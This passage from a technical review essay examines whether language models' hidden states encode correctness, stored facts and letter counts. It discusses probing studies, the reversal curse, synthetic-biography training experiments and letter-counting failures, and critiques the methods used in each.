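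TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions, so cloze scoring does badly on it because people often write the wrong answers. Armstrong and colleagues' five models scored between 28.7% and 39.5% this way, and between 72.1% and 81.2% with a direction fitted to 50 TruthfulQA questions, by far the largest gains on any benchmark. But a direction fitted to science questions didn't work on TruthfulQA, and in two of the three models examined the two directions were nearly perpendicular. Armstrong and colleagues take this to mean that models represent factual correctness and resistance to misconceptions separately. The TruthfulQA direction may instead reflect how the right answers are worded, for example if they tend to be more cautious than the wrong ones. A classifier given only the text of the answers could distinguish these explanations.

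### Hard questions and wrong answers

Other studies measure how much hidden states add to error detectors that already use everything available from the model's output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a baseline from the text of the question and answer, the token probabilities, the agreement between repeated samples, and surface features such as length. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity questions. One task required the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that didn't exist. Adding hidden states to the baseline raised the AUROC for detecting these errors by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. There was little room for improvement, since the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen. On multiple-choice questions the gains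 were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, but Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline included the model's full response.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar result with a simpler baseline, which predicted whether small models would answer correctly from features of the prompt, such as the question's category. Adding the models' hidden states raised the accuracy of these predictions by at most 3.0 percentage points, which was within the variation between test splits, and lowered it by 2.5 points on obscure questions. Hidden states were more useful for predicting whether a model would refuse or make up an answer. The paper's explanation is that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its hidden states must encode that, whereas correctness depends on the outside world, so the hidden states need not encode it.

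These small gains don't contradict Gekhman and colleagues, because both studies that found them compared answers to different questions. In such comparisons, much of the difference between right and wrong answers comes from the difficulty of the questions, which the text alone can reveal. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared answers both across questions and within the same question, using models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the written reasoning, hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still helped to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. K only compares answers to the same question, so evidence that probes mainly detect difficulty doesn't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result.

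### Signals that other models don't share

If a probe mainly detects how difficult a question is, it should work almost as well on another model's hidden states. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using hidden states from the end of the question, before any answer. Some probes read that model's own hidden states, and others read those of another model given the same question. They also tried probes on a model designed to represent text for search and comparison.

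On three sets of factual questions, the best outside probe predicted Llama's and Qwen's errors about as well as each model's own probe did. Gemma's own probe beat the best outside probe by about 0.02 AUROC, but probes on Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best at predicting the other models' errors. Gemma's advantage may therefore come from representing questions better in general.

But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so if Gemma's hidden states indicate that Gemma will answer correctly, they also indicate that Llama probably will. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own probe then did better than the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by 0.015 to 0.034.

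This is good evidence that hidden states contain some information about a model's own memory that an outside observer can't get from the question, but the signal appears weak. The reported differences imply that the models' own probes had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, averaged over layers. The selection of questions also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. Llama fails on these questions whenever Gemma succeeds, so any sign in Gemma's hidden states that Gemma will succeed would mislead a probe that uses them to predict Llama's success.

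The advantage was close to zero in early layers and became reliable between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, which Ashuach and colleagues link to the retrieval of facts from memory. At the best single layer, it reached 0.08 for Gemma on one dataset. They found no consistent advantage at any depth on maths problems, where difficulty seems to depend more on the problem's structure than on what a particular model has memorised. They didn't change any hidden states, so they can't say whether the models use the signal. Even a perfect version of the signal would only predict wrong answers, without supplying the right ones.

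### Recall or truth

Hidden states might also contain little information about whether an answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that they mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may say he was born there instead of in Honolulu. That error comes from the same kind of recall that produces right answers, whereas a birthplace the model invents for an obscure person does not.

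To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete 12,293 factual statements, then reran the models while blocking attention from the subject's name. Attention carries information between positions in the text. They labelled an error as associated with the subject if the blocking changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average right answer, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

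Separate probes, each trained to distinguish right answers from one kind of error, worked better for unassociated errors than for associated ones. A probe on the last token's hidden state had an AUROC of 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones in Llama, and 0.92 and 0.63 in Mistral. Fine-tuning Llama to refuse also worked better for unassociated errors. It refused to answer 82% of new cases after training on examples of that kind, but only 33% of new associated cases after training on associated errors.

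So a probe may work well on a typical dataset mostly because it does well on questions about obscure subjects. The errors it misses tend to be about popular subjects, since associated errors made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular. Hidden states may still contain some information about truth, because the probe had an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors, while the probability of Llama's answer scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

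In the Volvo question, too, a strong association leads to a wrong answer, but the probe ranked the right answers first. The probe may have measured how strongly Gemma associated each company with the bus when given the company's name. For a simple fact, knowing the answer may consist mostly of such an association. But a probe that measures association would rank a false answer first if training had linked the subject more strongly to that answer. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, give another reason for caution. They partly reproduced earlier findings that hidden states encode truth, but found that the probes generalised poorly to statements that models had generated.

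### Stored facts that frontier models fail to recall

All of these probes were used on open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't read the hidden states of the leading commercial models, but they can test whether a model reproduces a fact in one context but not in another. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

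The study counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in something like its original setting. One such fact is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist of the Scottish band Love and Money. In the first test, the model has to continue the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. In the second, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished sentence. The model answers each test eight times without writing any reasoning first. The fact counts as encoded if most of the gradable answers to either test are right.

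The fact counts as known only if the model can answer four short questions without the article, again with most answers right on each. In two differently worded questions, the model must name the bassist who helped to form Love and Money. In the other two, which reverse the question, it must name the band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. Calderon and colleagues call a fact that is encoded but not known a recall failure.

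GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% when they answered without thinking first. Small models more often lacked the facts altogether. Gemma 3 1B failed the encoding tests for 85% of facts, compared with 23% for Gemma 3 27B. The 1B model's failures also show that the article's opening, given as context, doesn't simply give the answer away, though a stronger model may be better at working the answer out from it.

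But the scoring rule exaggerates the difference between encoding and recall. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four of the others. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%, even though the article made no difference. Real results for the same fact are surely correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but the rule probably still accounts for part of the gap.

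Chance variation between tests could also explain part of a finding about rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and recalled 84.6% of those it encoded. For the least visited fifth, it encoded 94.5% and recalled 63.3% of those. Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are mostly stored but hard to reach. However, if the tests were independent and the model had a 96% chance of passing each one for facts from the most visited pages and an 89% chance for facts from the least visited, the recall figures would be almost the same, at 85% and 63%, and both encoding rates would be above 98%.

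Results on single types of question avoid most of this problem. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the questions ran in the same direction as the article, and 74% when they were reversed. When given four options, most of the models did at least as well on reversed questions as on direct ones. A model that can pick out "Love and Money" from a list has stored some link from Paterson to the band, even if it can't produce the name unaided. Gekhman and colleagues found the same difference between recognising and producing an answer with P(True) and probes. The order in which training presents a fact may make it hard to recall from the other direction.

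When Calderon and colleagues let the models think before answering, the share of facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded but couldn't recall fell to 11% or 12%. Across the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall without it, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the difference between them from 9 points to 2.

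Writing more text before answering helps models state these facts, even though the facts need no chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model to retrieve what it has stored. They found that in models trained to reason, repeated answers to a question became more consistently correct, which counts against the explanation that reasoning makes answers more varied and some happen to be right. The difference in recovery rates also supports their conclusion, although some of the encoded facts may have failed only one of the four questions and needed little help.

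*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning lets models recall simple facts that are otherwise effectively unreachable. According to Calderon and colleagues' summary of that work, the extra tokens provide more computation, and the related facts that a model writes down prime it to recall the answer. But a model that invents a related fact is more likely to get the final answer wrong.

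Recovering a fact through thinking shows that the model's weights store it, but not that the hidden states contained it at the end of the question. By the time the model answers, it has done more computation and is processing a longer text, which may now mention Glasgow, Friends Again and the other members of the band. Adjusting only the readout at the end of the original question might therefore not have recovered the fact.

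Training can improve this kind of search. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and search-engine questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. By default, the models did not reason about stored facts as well as they could, perhaps because reasoning training usually rewards solutions in maths and programming. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to factual questions helped them recall more of these facts.

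## Facts memorised in training that questions cannot retrieve

A frontier model can complete a Wikipedia sentence correctly and still fail a direct question about the same fact. Outside researchers don't know how often, or in what words, the fact appeared in its training text, so they can't easily find the cause. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by inventing every fact and training small models from scratch.

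### Invented biographies

"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1" uses generated biographies of 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's home city. The attributes are chosen at random, except that the employer's home city depends on the employer. Each biography has one sentence per attribute. The biography of Anya Briar Forger begins with her birth on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, and ends with her job at Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

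A version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights learned the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in its training data.

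When trained on one biography per person, with the facts in a fixed order, the model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million weights also failed, even after training on every biography 1,350 times. Fully fine-tuned models answered nearly all the questions they had trained on, so the question format wasn't the obstacle. A fine-tuning method that changes fewer weights raised accuracy only slightly, which suggests that forgetting during fine-tuning wasn't the main cause either.

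Changing the biographies made much more difference:

| Training text | Right answers in the test |
|---|---|
| One biography per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography per person, random order | 4.4% |
| Five biographies, reworded, fixed order | 41% |
| Five biographies, same sentences, random orders | 70% |
| Five biographies, reworded, random orders | 96.6% |
| One biography, fixed order, with questions about half the people mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

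The last row shows that a model can learn to answer from a single biography if it sees questions early enough. But questions made up 80% of that training text, far more than in ordinary training.

### What the probes found

Allen-Zhu and Li used two kinds of probe to find where the models encode an attribute. Each combines a linear classifier on the last layer with a small trainable adjustment to the vectors that represent the input tokens.

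One probe uses the hidden state just before each attribute in a biography to predict all six attributes. When the language model was trained on one fixed-order biography per person, the probe's accuracy for the employer stayed around 2% through the earlier sentences, then jumped to almost 100% at the word just before the employer's name. When the model was trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probe predicted all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

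The other probe gives the model only the person's name. Across the different kinds of training text, its accuracy closely tracked that of the answers. This evidence is only partly independent, because the probe and the fine-tuning both try to get from a name to an attribute by making limited changes to the same network. But the two probes gave consistent results. A linear classifier can decode the employer at the name if the training text was varied, but otherwise only after the model has read the words that normally come before the employer.

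The hidden state at the name still identifies Anya, but it lacks usable information about her employer. The weights can produce "Meta" from the full biography, so a model that recited the biography first might well answer correctly, but fine-tuning trained it to answer immediately.

### Why the loss permits this

The loss has one term for each token, and for Anya's employer that term is:

−log p(Meta | Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996 … She had a professional role at)

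The text before "Meta" gives Anya Briar Forger's name, birth date, birth city, university and major. The loss on "Meta" falls to almost zero once the model gives it a probability near 1, whichever of these clues it uses. Her name identifies her, but so do her birth date and birth city together. There are 67,200 possible dates and 200 cities, or about 13.4 million combinations, so fewer than 1% of the 100,000 people share both with someone else. A model that links "October 2, 1996, Princeton" to Meta can therefore have the same loss as one that links "Anya Briar Forger" to Meta.

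A question about a person's employer gives the name without the date or the city, and the loss on the biographies never measures how well the model predicts the employer from the name alone. Fine-tuning can teach the model to use existing links from names to attributes, but it can't create the missing links for people it includes no questions about.

If the sentences are reordered so that the employer comes first, the name is the only clue to who the person is. A model can use a link from the name to the employer in any order, but a link from the birth date helps only if the date has already appeared.

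The results for a single biography in random order fit this account. Each attribute comes first for about a sixth of people. If the model could predict a birth city at the first position only for people whose biography starts with it, and guessed for everyone else, the probe would score about 19%, and it scored 19.2%. Yet the model answered only 4.4% of questions correctly, so putting an attribute first in one biography isn't enough to make it retrievable by questions. The link may also depend on the wording of the sentence, since Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that a birth date can become easier to decode after a phrase such as "was born on".

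A further experiment kept some pairs of sentences together, so that the birth date always came before the birth city. The probe then predicted the city much better once the date had appeared. A model trained to fill in hidden words from both sides, rather than predict left to right, also failed on most attributes that were several words long, apparently because it could predict "Bellevue" from the neighbouring "WA" without using the person's name.

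### The reversal curse

The order of information within a sentence can have the same effect. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI base model, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts put the name first and thirty put the description first, each with 30 paraphrases in the same order.

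For the facts with the description first, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. For the facts with the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help.

The logits showed no sign of the reversed fact either. When the training statement put the name before the description, the correct name was no more probable after the description than a random name from the training data, so shifting a threshold couldn't have recovered the answer. But when the prompt contained the original statement, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it correctly 97% to 100% of the time.

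Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiments, because GPT-4's training text is unknown and the reverse questions covered only the parents it had already named.

### A separate entry for each direction

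A one-layer model shows how training in one direction can leave the other unchanged. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, study a model that scores an answer y, given a name s and a relation r, as:

score(y | s, r) = ½ W[y, s] + ½ W[y, r]

Here W is a table of weights with a row for each answer and a column for each input. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises W[Bob, Alice], but the question "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on a different entry, W[Alice, Bob]. They prove, under simplifying assumptions that include fixed attention, that training only on husbands leaves every possible wife with the same score. This formalises an explanation that Berglund and colleagues had sketched, in which each update is chosen only to improve the prediction of B from A, even if the model will later need to predict A from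 B.

Ma and colleagues then prove that statements such as "The name of Bob is Bob" can fill in the missing entry. In a simplified case with just Alice and Bob, the two name statements and the forward fact set three of the four entries in the table to 1:

| Answer | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | x |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

The remaining entry, x, is the reversed fact. In the model, gradient descent favours tables with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and tends to be lower when rows repeat. The norm is about 2.24 if x is 0 and 2 if x is 1, so training favours storing the reversed fact, although no example states it.

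The remedy worked less well in a real model. On 100 invented couples, Llama-3.2-1B reversed none of the facts when trained on the forward direction alone, and about half when the extra statements were added. "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work, so the team had to use "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". This comes close to teaching the reversed relation, since the model only has to connect "Alice's husband" with Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but 10% for three-token names.

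### Names made of several tokens

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, also found that reversal depends on how names are represented in the model's input. They trained standard transformers on some facts in both directions and on others in only one. When each person was a single symbol with its own vector, the models learned to reverse the one-direction facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank) between 0.81 and 0.98. Accuracy was 0.0% when each person had a two-token name.

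So next-token training doesn't rule out reversal. Wang and Sun propose two causes for the failure with ordinary names. The first is that a model represents a person in its lower layers when it reads the name and in its upper layers when it is about to write the name, and nothing in training ensures that the two representations match. The second is that similar names activate overlapping parts of the network, so learning a fact about one person can change the representation of another.

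They tested these explanations by changing the architecture. A model that predicted the representation of the next person, instead of the tokens of the name, could reverse facts. It did worse with more layers or when more people shared a first or last name, and better with a memory layer that kept the names apart. The memory layer didn't help a standard model. These results support both proposed causes, but the design isn't yet a remedy for ordinary text, because they had to know in advance where each name was and that each name referred to one person.

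### Training in both directions

Other remedies train the model to predict the first name from the second. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Masked training hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to restore them.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested how masking during training affects a model's ability to answer reversed questions. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, models given ordinary next-token training answered almost no reversed questions correctly. With masked training, BERT reached 86.4% accuracy, and Gemma-3 4B, a next-token model, reached 45.0% with an adapted version of the method. Accuracy fell to 0% when training never masked the name that the reversed question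 asks for.

A further experiment tested whether successful models store a single fact that works in both directions. The hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear probe was also used to distinguish fact-reverse pairs from pairs of different facts, based on the difference between the hidden states in each pair. For Gemma, the probe did no better than chance when the different facts were unrelated. This suggests that training added a second entry for the reverse direction, though a linear probe would miss a nonlinear link between the two entries.

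Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that masking alone does not fully explain the effect. The answer comes before B in the training blank "___ is B" but after B in the reverse question. In their one-layer model, B contributes α × Y[A, B] to the score for A, where Y[A, B] is a table entry. Only the weight α depends on the positions of the words, so training on the first arrangement also helps with the second. As in Ma and colleagues' model, A to B and B to A have separate entries. Masked training fills both because it hides both names at different times.

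### Stored facts and the cues that reach them

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) treats the reversal curse as one case of a broader failure. The title refers to experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, but later went straight to the food or water when they needed it. Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks mostly fail to learn things that are not yet useful to them, because training stores information in a form suited to the task at hand.

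In one experiment, a transformer learned to recite 4,096 codebooks, each of which maps 40 symbols to code symbols, and to encode messages with them. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a training message. The model could recite the definition of these symbols, and could encode the symbols if the definition was in the prompt. But when it had to encode them from memory, its accuracy was close to zero.

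A test of whether the weights store a fact must specify the cue, meaning the text that prompts the model to recall it. A model reciting a codebook starts from its identifier and goes through the definition in order, but to encode a message it has to start from a symbol in the middle. Similarly, the model can recall Anya's employer from the text of her biography but not from her name. If the cue in a question doesn't lead to the fact, changing how the answer is read from the model may not help.

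With the relevant training document back in the prompt, the model solved both the codebook and the reversal tasks. The researchers chose the document, so the experiment doesn't show that a system could find it on its own. The model also needed training examples that encouraged it to use information in the prompt. Without them, it solved only about 12% of the reversals and 6% of the codebook tests, even with the right document.

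### Ordinary training text

The problem is probably less severe for models trained on ordinary text than these near-total failures suggest, because ordinary text repeats many facts in different words and orders. Allen-Zhu and Li found that this variety can also help with facts that appear only once. They added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and reordered biographies, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy for the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies to link attributes to names in general.

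This benefit depended on the added text resembling the other biographies. Adding Wikipedia and books instead of celebrity biographies didn't solve the problem, and celebrity biographies helped less when their format differed from the others. A rare fact in an unusual kind of document may therefore remain hard to retrieve. More data doesn't remove such cases, because a few names account for most mentions and many appear only rarely. Golovneva and colleagues say that the reversal curse persists for this reason even after training on trillions of tokens.

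Evidence from real text is similar but harder to interpret. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled which Wikipedia passages mention each person, place or thing, then trained models with up to one billion weights on the text. The models reached 7.4% accuracy on a set of factual questions, but 66% on those whose subject and answer often appear together. They also learned facts better when the text used names instead of phrases such as "the team", much as repeating the full name had helped in the invented biographies. But facts that appear often also tend to appear in more varied wording, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of variety.

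The rare facts may also be missing from these models. Allen-Zhu and Li's small model was trained on each biography 540 times, enough to memorise it, whereas Gottesman and colleagues' models made at most six passes through Wikipedia. When a model fails to answer a question, researchers can't tell whether it stored the fact unless they also test whether it can complete the original text, as Calderon and colleagues did.

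Berglund and colleagues expected that large and varied training sets would partly mask the reversal curse, since useful facts often appear in both orders. The modest gap between direct and reversed questions in GPT-5 is consistent with this. But without access to the training text, researchers can't tell whether GPT-5 inferred the reversed facts or was trained on text that stated them in that order.

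## Counting letters and retrieving stated values

In the biography experiments, the model stored a fact in its weights, but the question didn't retrieve it. Counting the r's in "strawberry" needs no stored fact about the world, because the word is in the question, yet language models got it wrong for years.

### Why tokens hide spelling

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation. A model receives "strawberry" as a few tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and each token enters the network as one vector. The input doesn't show that "berry" contains two r's, so the model has to learn this indirectly, for example from training text that spells words out. GPT-4 could spell almost every single-token word, but the smaller models that researchers can look inside are worse at it. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) used models with about 7 billion parameters because those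 with around 3 billion couldn't spell single tokens accurately enough.

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked open models to count all the characters in a word. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words that form one token to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Words with more tokens are also longer, so this fall alone doesn't show that tokenization caused it. A comparison with random strings of the same lengths controls for this. Random strings break into smaller tokens (about 1.9 characters each, compared with 3.2 for English words), so less of their spelling is hidden inside each token. Across five character tasks and one text-extraction task, results for English and random text differed significantly in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random text was easier in 23 of them.

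But tokenization may matter less when the question is about one particular letter. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy on counting tasks depended strongly on how many times the character occurred, and less on how the tokenizer split the word.

### A count that probes can read

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that small models often compute the right count, which their last layers then suppress. They tested Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, and the model had to give the number as its next token. The base models scored close to 33%, no better than guessing, and most of the instruction-tuned ones scored around 40%. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models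 spread their answers about evenly over the three counts regardless of the word.

The team then trained a separate linear probe for each letter to predict its count from the hidden states. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on individual tokens were more than 90% accurate in the early layers. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80% in most layers, and the other models gave similar results. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy was below 80% at every layer. Datta and colleagues say that the count could be decoded whether or not the model answered correctly.

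They didn't use control tasks, on the grounds that no word in the test data appeared in the training data. A probe that had only memorised words would therefore fail. That is a fair answer to the problem that control tasks were designed to detect, but a probe can also use patterns that different words share. If it has learned from "kindness" that words ending in "ness" have at least two s's, it will do well on "sadness". A classifier given only the word's tokens and length would show how much of the probe's accuracy such patterns could explain.

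The probes also had an easier task than the model. Their training data included words without the letter, and telling zero occurrences from one is probably easier than telling two from three. So few words contain a rare letter such as q twice that its probe could only have learned to tell zero from one. Each probe was also trained for a single letter, whereas the model had to identify which letter the question was about.

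A linear probe may even do the counting itself. The number of r's in "strawberry" is the sum of those in its tokens:

r's in "str" + r's in "aw" + r's in "berry" = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

If the hidden state at the end of the word contains traces of all three tokens, a probe trained to count r's can learn how many r's each token contributes and add them up. The hidden state would then contain the word's spelling, but the model might never have computed the count. One could check this by applying the probe for r to prompts that ask about b. If it predicted the number of r's just as well, it would be relying on the spelling in general rather than on the model's answer to the question.

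### Do late layers suppress the right count?

The evidence for suppression comes mainly from the logit lens, which applies the model's readout to earlier layers. Datta and colleagues took about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. At each layer, they measured the gap between the probability of the answer that the model eventually gave and the probability of the right one:

gap = P(answer given) − P(right answer)

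The gap grew in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the paper attributes about 4% of probability to the second-last layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately), 9% to the last layer's attention and 8% to its MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, it attributes about 7.5% to the last layer's MLP and only 0.2% to its attention.

These figures don't show that the right answer was ever more probable than the wrong one. On a wrongly answered prompt, the gap between them must be positive in the final layer, because the model outputs its most probable token. In early layers the gap will usually be close to zero, because the lens assigns little probability to any number. Suppose the right answer is 2, and the lens assigns both "1" and "2" a probability of 0.02 in a middle layer. If the final probabilities are 0.45 for "1" and 0.30 for "2", the gap has grown from 0 to 0.15, although the right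 answer has become 15 times as probable. Even a model with no information about the count would show a growing gap on the prompts it got wrong.

Activation patching gave limited support. Datta and colleagues copied internal states between prompts with different words or letters, such as a question about the a's in "apple" and one about the a's in "ada". They found no attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) dedicated to carrying the count. Most heads restored less than 5% of the difference between the two runs. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying one late head's output from the run where a count was correct instead reduced the preference for that count by 10% to 15%. The paper places this head in the final layer but labels it layer 32, although the model's layers are numbered 0 to 35.

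The patching experiments used only pairs of prompts where the model preferred the right count to the average of the other two. The logit lens results came from wrong answers, so the head's effect doesn't explain them. Datta and colleagues also didn't try to repair the output, for example by removing the last MLP and checking whether accuracy rose above 33%.

An even simpler test would be to subtract each count's average logit from its logit on every prompt. If Qwen's answers then improved, its output already contained some information about the count, but a bias towards 1 was masking it, as in the miscalibrated toy model. If they didn't improve, but a well-controlled probe could still read the count from the final hidden state, the count would be concealed. Until someone runs this test, a weak signal combined with a strong bias towards 1 explains the results as well as suppression does.

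### Letter counting with written working

Leading models now count letters well if they write the letters out. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested six commercial models, all of which their developers have since followed with newer ones. They asked each model five questions, 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with it set to high. Two questions were about "raspberry" and three were about invented words such as "waspbewwy".

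| Model | Right, reasoning off | Right, reasoning on | Answers spelling out the word, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column explains much of the difference between developers. With reasoning off, the Claude models still usually spelled the word out in their visible answers, so their perfect scores don't show that they can count without written working. The OpenAI models rarely spelled it out. GPT-5.4 miscounted the w's in "waspbewwy" all 100 times with reasoning off and got them right all 100 times with it on. But with reasoning off, it still correctly counted the five b's in "baspbebbby" 90 times out of 100. Datta and colleagues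 conclude that larger models have the same problem, but the largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 can evidently count some letters in unfamiliar words without writing them out. Five questions are too few to tell why it succeeds on some words and not others.

Invented words are a better test of letter counting than famous ones. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents evidence that developers trained recent models on the "strawberry" question. ChatGPT's official account announced in April 2026 that it could finally answer that question, but it answered incorrectly when users asked about "cranberry", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many rs* (2026).

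Models struggle to count long lists even when tokenization doesn't hide the items. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026), Dai and Fan asked more than 100 model variants to count repeated symbols in lists such as "a, a, a". Every model was accurate up to some length and then failed abruptly, often giving a round number. Reasoning models used many more tokens than matching versions without reasoning, but could count only slightly further, and sometimes less far.

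Dai and Fan also examined the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, which made its first error at 27 items. While the model was counting correctly, a single direction in these states tracked the count almost linearly. This pattern disappeared at the length where the answers failed, and the correct number's logit advantage also shrank, sometimes becoming negative. Moving the hidden states along the counting direction didn't reliably restore the correct answer. The simplest explanation is that the model loses the count before the readout. However, Dai and Fan fitted the direction only to successful runs, so it could miss longer counts that the model encodes differently.

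### Values that the prompt states

A model can also misreport a value that is already written in its context. Halimeh and colleagues graded only final answers because a model sometimes numbers the letters correctly in its reasoning and then gives the wrong total. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, studied this error with prompts that state the answer. A prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", sets KEY2 to "banana" after some filler, and asks for KEY1 after more filler. There are about 50 possible values, so guessing is right about 2% of the time. In the hard version, the filler also repeats the competing value, "banana", 12 times.

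The team distinguishes gating errors, where the model's top token isn't one of the possible values, from binding errors, where the model gives one of the values but the wrong one. With 256 filler tokens in each gap, Qwen2.5-3B answered 20.0% of the hard prompts correctly, and 64% of its errors were binding errors.

In a test of roughly 200 of these binding errors, a linear probe on the last layer, at the position where the model answers, recovered the right value 73.9% of the time. A probe on a middle layer recovered it only 8.3% of the time, and one on the input vectors 1.9%. So the value became readable at that position only in the second half of the network, after attention had brought it from earlier in the prompt. The readout then gave another value a higher logit than the right one.

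This is better evidence of unused information than the letter-counting probes, because the probe and the readout apply similar linear operations to the same hidden state. But Karim and colleagues don't report how often the right value came second in the logits. In another run of the same task, it trailed the best wrong value by an average of 1.81 logits, which corresponds to about one-sixth of the probability. If "apple" usually came second to "banana", the logits already contained information about the right value, and lowering the score of the repeated word might be enough to correct the answer. With 512 filler tokens, the average gap was 7.3 logits, and the probe's accuracy fell to 39%.

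Karim and colleagues also propose a measure called routing efficiency:

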